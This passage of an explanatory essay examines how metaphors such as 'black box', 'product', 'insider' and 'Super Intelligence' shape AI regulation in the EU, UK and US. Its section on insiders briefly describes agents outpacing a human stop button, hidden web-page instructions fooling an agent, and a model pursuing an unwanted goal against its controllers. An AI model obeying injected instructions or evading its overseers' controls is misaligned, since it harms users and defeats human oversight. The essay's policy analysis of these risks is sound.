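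People would naturally demand a different kind of assurance under each comparison. Nobody expects a manufacturer to prove that a printing press is safe for society, but a drug company must report trials on patients, and many countries must let inspectors check their nuclear material. However, Congress did not create the licensing agency, so a striking comparison in a hearing may have no effect on the law.

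### Five stages from invention to court ruling

Matthijs Maas, who wrote the Institute for Law & AI's 2023 survey of 55 analogies, sorts them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain), how it works (an agent), how people relate to it (a slave), what people use it for (a weapon) or what it does to the world (a pollutant). He argues that such comparisons can affect a technology at five stages:

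1. **Invention.** In the early 2000s General Motors cancelled its electric car. Some historians think engineers kept working on electric cars partly because they had come to see them as computers on wheels.
2. **Research into effects.** The comparison between software code and legal texts encouraged lawyers to study what code does to society.
3. **The political agenda.** Campaigners against blinding lasers and landmines succeeded partly by describing the injuries. The phrase "killer robots" has been less effective.
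4. **Policymaking.** People debating nanotechnology compared it early on to asbestos and genetically modified crops, which drew attention to some problems and away from others.
5. **Legislation and court rulings.** Artists suing the makers of image generators call the programs collage tools that store compressed copies of their pictures. Others compare them to an art inspector who measures every picture, which makes training sound more like study than copying.

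When courts apply a law, the comparison they choose can affect who is liable. Section 230, a US law passed in 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker might share some of that protection if a court treats the chatbot as a kind of search engine. But if the court decides that the chatbot creates new content, the maker could be liable for false statements the chatbot makes about real people.

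Maas's clearest example from internet policy is "cyberspace". For over a decade, the US military treated computer networks as a domain of conflict, like land, sea, air and outer space. If a network is a territory, it seems natural for soldiers to defend it. Maas writes that this framing expanded the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

The timing is consistent with the idea that calling cyberspace a "domain" led to the new command. Pentagon strategy documents used the term by 2006, and the defence secretary ordered the command in 2009. But in 2008 malicious software from a memory stick had spread through the military's networks, including classified ones, and that breach could have prompted generals to want a new command whatever people called the network. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of Maas's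 argument, describes the term as rhetoric that "helped justify" the military's involvement, not as its cause.

A metaphor in an official document may therefore have shaped the rule, been used to justify a choice officials had already made, or appeared alongside the rule without affecting it. Maas accepts that metaphors do not determine policy by themselves. He notes that in the 2011 experiment on crime, most people who read crime described as a virus still favoured enforcement, though by a smaller majority than those who read it described as a beast. Later experiments found much smaller effects. Most of his evidence that metaphors influence policy comes from histories of single cases, in which many things changed at once.

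### From the black box to a duty to explain

The European Commission used the black box metaphor in a February 2020 white paper that prepared the way for the EU's AI Act. It listed "opacity ('black box-effect')" among four features of AI that could make existing laws hard to enforce, along with complexity, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour. The Commission was concerned that someone refused a job might be unable to find out how an AI system had contributed to the decision, and that an official might be unable to check whether the employer had broken discrimination law. A person injured by a product might also be unable to get the evidence needed to sue.

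This version of the metaphor makes it natural to demand records and reasons. The legislators who wrote the AI Act kept the link in the EU AI Act's *Recital 72*, part of the explanatory introduction, which calls for transparency to address "opacity and complexity". "Transparency" is a metaphor too, since it suggests replacing the sides of the box with glass. The Act uses it for several duties that would let people see very different things:

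| Part of the AI Act | What people must be able to learn | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | That they are dealing with an AI system, or that AI made or altered certain content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking the output of some systems already on the market |
| Article 13 | Enough for an organisation using a high-risk system to interpret and use its output properly | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
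| Article 86 | The role a high-risk system played in a decision about them, and the main elements of the decision | In doubt before December 2027 |

The later dates come from an amendment known as the AI Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. A chatbot's maker can comply by telling users that they are talking to a machine, even if this doesn't help anyone understand the machine better.

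Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". Suppose a bank buys a neural network that scores loan applications. The developer has to supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", so the developer could comply without tracing the computations behind any score. This concession is sensible because a stricter rule would have excluded most large networks, but the article requires much less than the phrase "opening the black box" suggests.

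Article 86 gives the rejected applicant a right to "clear and meaningful explanations". According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right covers decisions based on an AI system's output even when a person is involved, whereas the EU's data protection rule on automated decisions covers only decisions made without human involvement. The guide gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the right applies to listed high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems now start in December 2027. Lawyers may disagree about what an applicant can demand before then.

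After the decision, the bank might explain that missed payments counted heavily against the applicant, which could help the applicant correct a mistake in the records. But the bank may be unable to say whether this explanation describes what happened inside the network.

### One committee, two responses

British MPs used the same metaphor but moved towards a different demand. *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), an interim report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, lists a "Black Box challenge" among twelve challenges for AI policy. The committee summarised the problem as "Some AI models and tools cannot explain why they produce a particular result".

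Its witnesses disagreed about what to do. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt said society should demand more explicable systems, and that supposing future ones would inevitably be black boxes was "a counsel of despair". Andrew Hopkins, the head of a drug discovery company, said its models were not black boxes, because its scientists could connect a prediction to the data behind it. Doctors and researchers in Birmingham replied that other parts of medicine were "relatively black box", and that explanation should not be an absolute requirement for a treatment proven safe and effective. Adrian Joseph, of the telecoms company BT, called the human brain "the ultimate black box".

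Another witness, Michael Osborne, asked how far an AI should be able "to explain itself". That wording treats the model as a person who could give evidence about its own reasons. A chatbot's account of itself may not match its computations, so a law requiring such an account could produce fluent text but little assurance.

The committee avoided a common confusion by discussing secrecy separately, under the heading "Open-Source challenge". There it contrasted witnesses who wanted to let outsiders inspect code with developers who feared misuse.

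By its final report in May 2024, the committee had accepted that some models might stay unexplainable. In a press release carried by Wired-Gov, its chair, Greg Clark, said the black box challenge meant "we will need to change the way we think about assessing the technology". The proposed remedy was to test a model's outputs more thoroughly if people cannot find a bias by studying how it was built. The committee had moved from the popular sense of the metaphor towards the engineer's. The phrase stayed the same for nine months while the proposed remedy changed, so the phrase alone can't have determined the remedy.

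The demand for reasons is also older than the debate about neural networks. Since 1976, US law has entitled people who are refused credit to a statement of the specific reasons. A French law of 1978 gave people the right to know and challenge the reasoning in automated processing when its results were used against them. In 1995 the EU required companies to tell people the logic behind certain automated decisions. In April 2019, ten months before the white paper, the Commission's expert group included transparency in its seven requirements for AI. The opacity of neural networks made it harder to give people the reasons they were already entitled to, and "black box" was a convenient name for that opacity.

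The metaphor may still have led officials to look for the obstacle in the technology itself. The white paper lists opacity as a feature of AI technologies, although a bank can also keep a simple formula secret. In the Loomis case, the defendant complained that the sentencing tool was proprietary, which no advance in neural network research would have changed.

### Products, inspection and liability

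The EU also treats an AI system as a product, and this comparison shaped more of the AI Act's rules. European manufacturers of lifts, toys and medical devices already have to show that their goods meet safety requirements before selling them. Lawyers call this conformity assessment, and the CE mark signals that the manufacturer has done it. The Act requires the same mark for high-risk AI systems. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, the developer carries out the assessment itself. AI in a regulated product follows the rules for that product, which often involve an outside body.

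People who think of AI as a product will naturally ask for a specification, a test and a certificate. The Act also requires developers to make human oversight possible, where appropriate with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that safely halts the system. This requirement is useful for a system with one operator, but less useful for a model whose copies run on thousands of computers.

A safety test needs a standard. In May 2023 the European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write standards for high-risk AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records in its latest update that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on how a company should manage quality, and the rest were still in development. The delay was one reason legislators postponed the rules. Committees can be slow for many reasons, but it is telling that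 the first standard concerns management, since inspectors know much better how to check a firm's procedures than how to measure whether a neural network is safe.

The amendment also narrowed the definition of when software is a "safety component" of a product, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A system that does not meet the narrower definition may not be covered by the high-risk rules. A manufacturer and a regulator can disagree about whether a network that recognises pedestrians is part of a car's safety equipment, just as they might about a new kind of brake.

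The product comparison fits discrimination poorly. The Institute for Law & AI warns that product rules may miss effects on fundamental rights that are hard to describe as consumer harm. A rejected job applicant did not buy the recruitment software, and it may have worked exactly as the employer wanted. To cover such cases, the AI Act lists sensitive uses as well as dangerous products, so it extends the comparison instead of relying on it completely.

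Changes after a sale are another difficulty. If a company substantially modifies a high-risk system, it needs a new assessment, and another firm that makes such a change takes on the original developer's duties. This rule would work for a repair like the patch on the *Sultana*'s boiler, but it depends on recognising which changes are substantial. Betley and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and its answers on unrelated subjects changed. A firm that thought of this training as adjusting one component might not see any need for a new assessment.

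The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, governs claims for injuries caused by products and treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes either or both of these excessively difficult to prove, the claimant can instead show that they are likely, and the court will then presume them. The manufacturer can try to disprove the presumption.

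The directive's introduction mentions cases where a claimant would otherwise have to "explain the inner workings of an AI system". In such cases, a claim can succeed without anyone opening the black box. Like Congress in the steamboat law of 1838, the legislators decided that the maker should bear some of the cost of not knowing what went wrong. The rule gives the injured person a better chance of compensation, but it provides assurance before an accident only through the manufacturer's wish to avoid paying.

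Officials had reasons to choose product law that didn't depend on a metaphor. The EU has strong powers to regulate goods sold across its internal market, and it already had the inspectors, forms and conformity marks. The Commission probably chose product law partly because it was available, and calling AI a product made that choice easy to explain.

Comparing AI systems to products affected how the EU regulated them. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified systems mainly by their intended purpose, as one would a lift or a toy. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so the Council and Parliament had to add a chapter for such models, with duties that include documentation and, for the most capable, adversarial testing. The Commission can also request access to a model through its ordinary interface or by further technical means, including its source code, so its officials need not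 rely only on the model's outward behaviour.

### Funding research into an unread mind

If people think of a neural network as a mind that nobody can yet read, the natural response is to fund research into how to read it. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, proposes investing in interpretability, control and robustness. It describes the inner workings of the most advanced systems as "poorly understood" and notes that experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular output.

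The plan recommended a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), working with the government's centre for AI standards and the National Science Foundation. It also proposed making the subject a priority in the next national research strategy and holding a hackathon where academics would test systems for transparency and security weaknesses.

It justified the research budget on military grounds. An officer may not want to use a system whose behaviour is hard to predict when lives are at stake, so better understanding would let the armed forces use more AI. Someone who fears an unreadable mind might instead cite the same lack of understanding to support a ban on deploying AI until researchers can read it.

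Funding research burdens developers less than requiring explanation or inspection. Developers don't have to provide evidence about any model now in use, and they can keep selling the model while the research continues. The plan set no budget or deadline for the programme, so the recommendation alone doesn't show how much funding the idea attracted.

DARPA had also started a programme on explainable AI in 2017. To show that the later wording caused new research, a historian would have to show that agencies spent more on interpretability than they would have without it. Grants and contracts would be better evidence of this than the language of the plan, and would also show what officials meant by success.

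### "Super Intelligence" by order

The term "artificial intelligence" is itself a metaphor based on a human quality, as the European Parliament's *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021) notes. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to replace it with "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

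The order defines "Super Intelligence" as everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, whereas researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the legal definition, which covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for human-defined objectives. A junk-mail filter makes predictions for such an objective, so officials might have to call it Super Intelligence.

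*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition. Congress would still have to enact the definition. Until then, the order changes what agencies call the technology but not which systems the law covers.

The White House chose the name to convey promise and spoke of "limitless opportunities". Trump called the name more accurate, but also said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that people should be a little careful. A name meant as praise can thus lead people to demand restraint. If a system really exceeds human ability in every field, ordinary tests by human experts may not reveal everything it can do. It then seems natural to ask for proof that people can contain such a system before anyone builds it, though asking this of a junk-mail filter would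 make no sense.

This could cause trouble in legislation. In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. If a bill used the order's definition, a ban aimed at hypothetical machines would cover software in almost every office. Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would use "SI" only for a large language model that had reached or come close to what he called the high bar of super intelligence. Courts often give undefined terms their ordinary meaning, so Congress would need to define that threshold precisely.

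The new name has spread unevenly. Giella found that the State Department calls one of its international agreements a flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then uses "AI" four times later on the same page. Half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement still had "AI" in their names. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep using "AI".

A researcher could use this disagreement to study the effect of a name. Federal and Californian agencies now use different names for many of the same systems, and the federal definition did not change when the name did. If officials who write "SI" begin to demand different tests for the same software, the wording may be partly responsible. But the two governments differ in many other ways, so it would help to also compare each agency's demands before and after the order.

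### Insiders, pacing and capture

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed treating an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. Under his proposal, an authorised person should always be able to stop the model mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*).

A bank limits what each employee can access, requires a second signature for large payments, keeps logs and suspends an account when something looks wrong. These controls don't depend on knowing what employees are thinking. People who accept the insider comparison will therefore ask more about permissions and response times than about a model's internal computations. They can test the answers by staging an incident and timing how long the company takes to stop the model.

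Speed is where a human insider is a poor guide. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a minute and staff need three minutes to notice a problem and press the button:

20 actions a minute × 3 minutes = 60 actions

Even a working stop button comes too late if the agent's fourth action has already deleted the customer records, so the company would also need to block or delay that action. An agent also differs from an employee, who is one person with a career to lose, because a company can start a thousand copies of it in an afternoon, all with the same weakness.

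The comparison prepares people for an attacker who hides instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The agent can be fooled even if its developer did nothing wrong, much as an honest clerk can fall for a forged letter. But Nadella's two dangers don't include the disloyal employee, whom AI Futures Project had in mind when it compared AI control to running an intelligence agency. Restoring a model's passwords after an attack will not help if the model itself is pursuing an unwanted goal.

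The title of Amodei's November 2026 proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, contains two metaphors. "Frontier" suggests unexplored territory, and Maas thinks it can imply danger, opportunity and a wild space with little oversight. "Pace" suggests a journey that continues at a speed somebody sets. In 2025, Amodei had compared the field's progress to a bus that people can steer but not stop. In the 2026 proposal, he also wanted influence over its speed, though he still opposed a general pause.

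The proposed law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The driving metaphor makes it natural to demand a waiting period, because a period is easy to measure. But a 90-day wait provides no assurance unless someone tests the model during that time and can extend the wait if the results are bad.

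David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Economists use that phrase for a regulator that serves the companies it is supposed to control, as if they had taken it prisoner. The phrase leads people to ask who drafted the rule, whether small competitors can afford to comply and which companies gain, instead of asking for test results. These are fair questions about a plan from the head of a leading AI company. But the answers would not show whether a model is dangerous, since a self-interested company can still be right about the danger.

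Sanders used more alarming language, calling AI an "exploding and dangerous technology" and a national emergency. Someone who pictures an explosion will want to prevent it or get everyone out of the way rather than pace it, so a 90-day wait between models will sound far too weak. Voters who hear Amodei, Sacks and Sanders may disagree about whether AI is a journey, a business strategy or a bomb before they discuss any particular test.

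### How to tell whether a metaphor caused a rule

Researchers who study metaphors in political texts can show who used which metaphor and when, but they have more trouble showing its effect. Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, argues that they often invent new categories for each study and define "frame" differently, which makes their results hard to compare. He proposes a shared list of 49 frames, based on 685 metaphors in a database and a review of 82 earlier studies. A shared list would make counting more consistent, but it would not establish that legislators acted because of the metaphors.

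A simple calculation shows why counting isn't enough. Suppose "black box" appears in 9 of 10 official reports that led to a duty of explanation. That looks impressive until someone checks the reports that led to no such duty and finds the phrase in 8 of 10:

0.9 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 1.1

The phrase is then only 1.1 times as likely to appear in a report that led to the duty as in one that did not, which is almost no evidence of a connection. A researcher who collects only the laws that passed cannot make this comparison. Even a large difference could mean that officials who already wanted explanations chose the metaphor that suited them.

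Better evidence would come from the order of events, from drafts and private papers, and from what happened when the comparison changed:

| Evidence | The metaphor shaped the rule | It justified an earlier choice | It merely accompanied the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | People use the comparison before anyone proposes the rule | The proposal comes first | No consistent order |
| Drafts and private papers | Drafters derive requirements from the comparison | Drafters give other reasons, then add the comparison for the public | Drafters hardly discuss it |
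| A new comparison | Officials change the proposed requirements | The requirements stay but support for them changes | Neither changes |

By these tests, the black box metaphor probably did not create Europe's duty to explain, since the duty is older, but it may have helped the Commission justify extending that duty. The case of product law is more mixed. The EU's powers and existing agencies explain the original choice, but the EU later had to add a chapter for general-purpose models, which suggests that the drafters had carried over the assumption that each system has a fixed purpose. For Cyber Command, private papers from before and after the 2008 breach would be more useful than another count of speeches about cyberspace.

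Some direct evidence about legislators also comes from *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), in which Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave decision problems to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians' willingness to take risks depended strongly on how the options were framed, and overall they were at least as prone to common errors of judgment as ordinary citizens. Political experience evidently doesn't make people immune to wording. But the problems were about risk and loss, and none used a metaphor to explain a technology.

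For *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank to email messages about AI policy to more than 7,000 US state legislators. They found that a story attracted about as much interest as expert information did. They measured interest by actions such as opening a link, which don't show how a legislator would vote. A story contains characters and events as well as any metaphors, so the result can't show the effect of a metaphor alone.

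The same method could test a metaphor's effect on legislators. Researchers could send them a short briefing on a real bill, in two versions assigned at random. Both would contain the same facts, but one would compare a neural network to an engine and the other would compare it to a brain. The researchers could then ask what evidence a developer should have to provide before selling the system, and later check which amendments each group proposed. Because legislators talk to each other, it would be safer to give everyone in a legislature the same version, but with only 50 states, the experiment could then miss a small effect.
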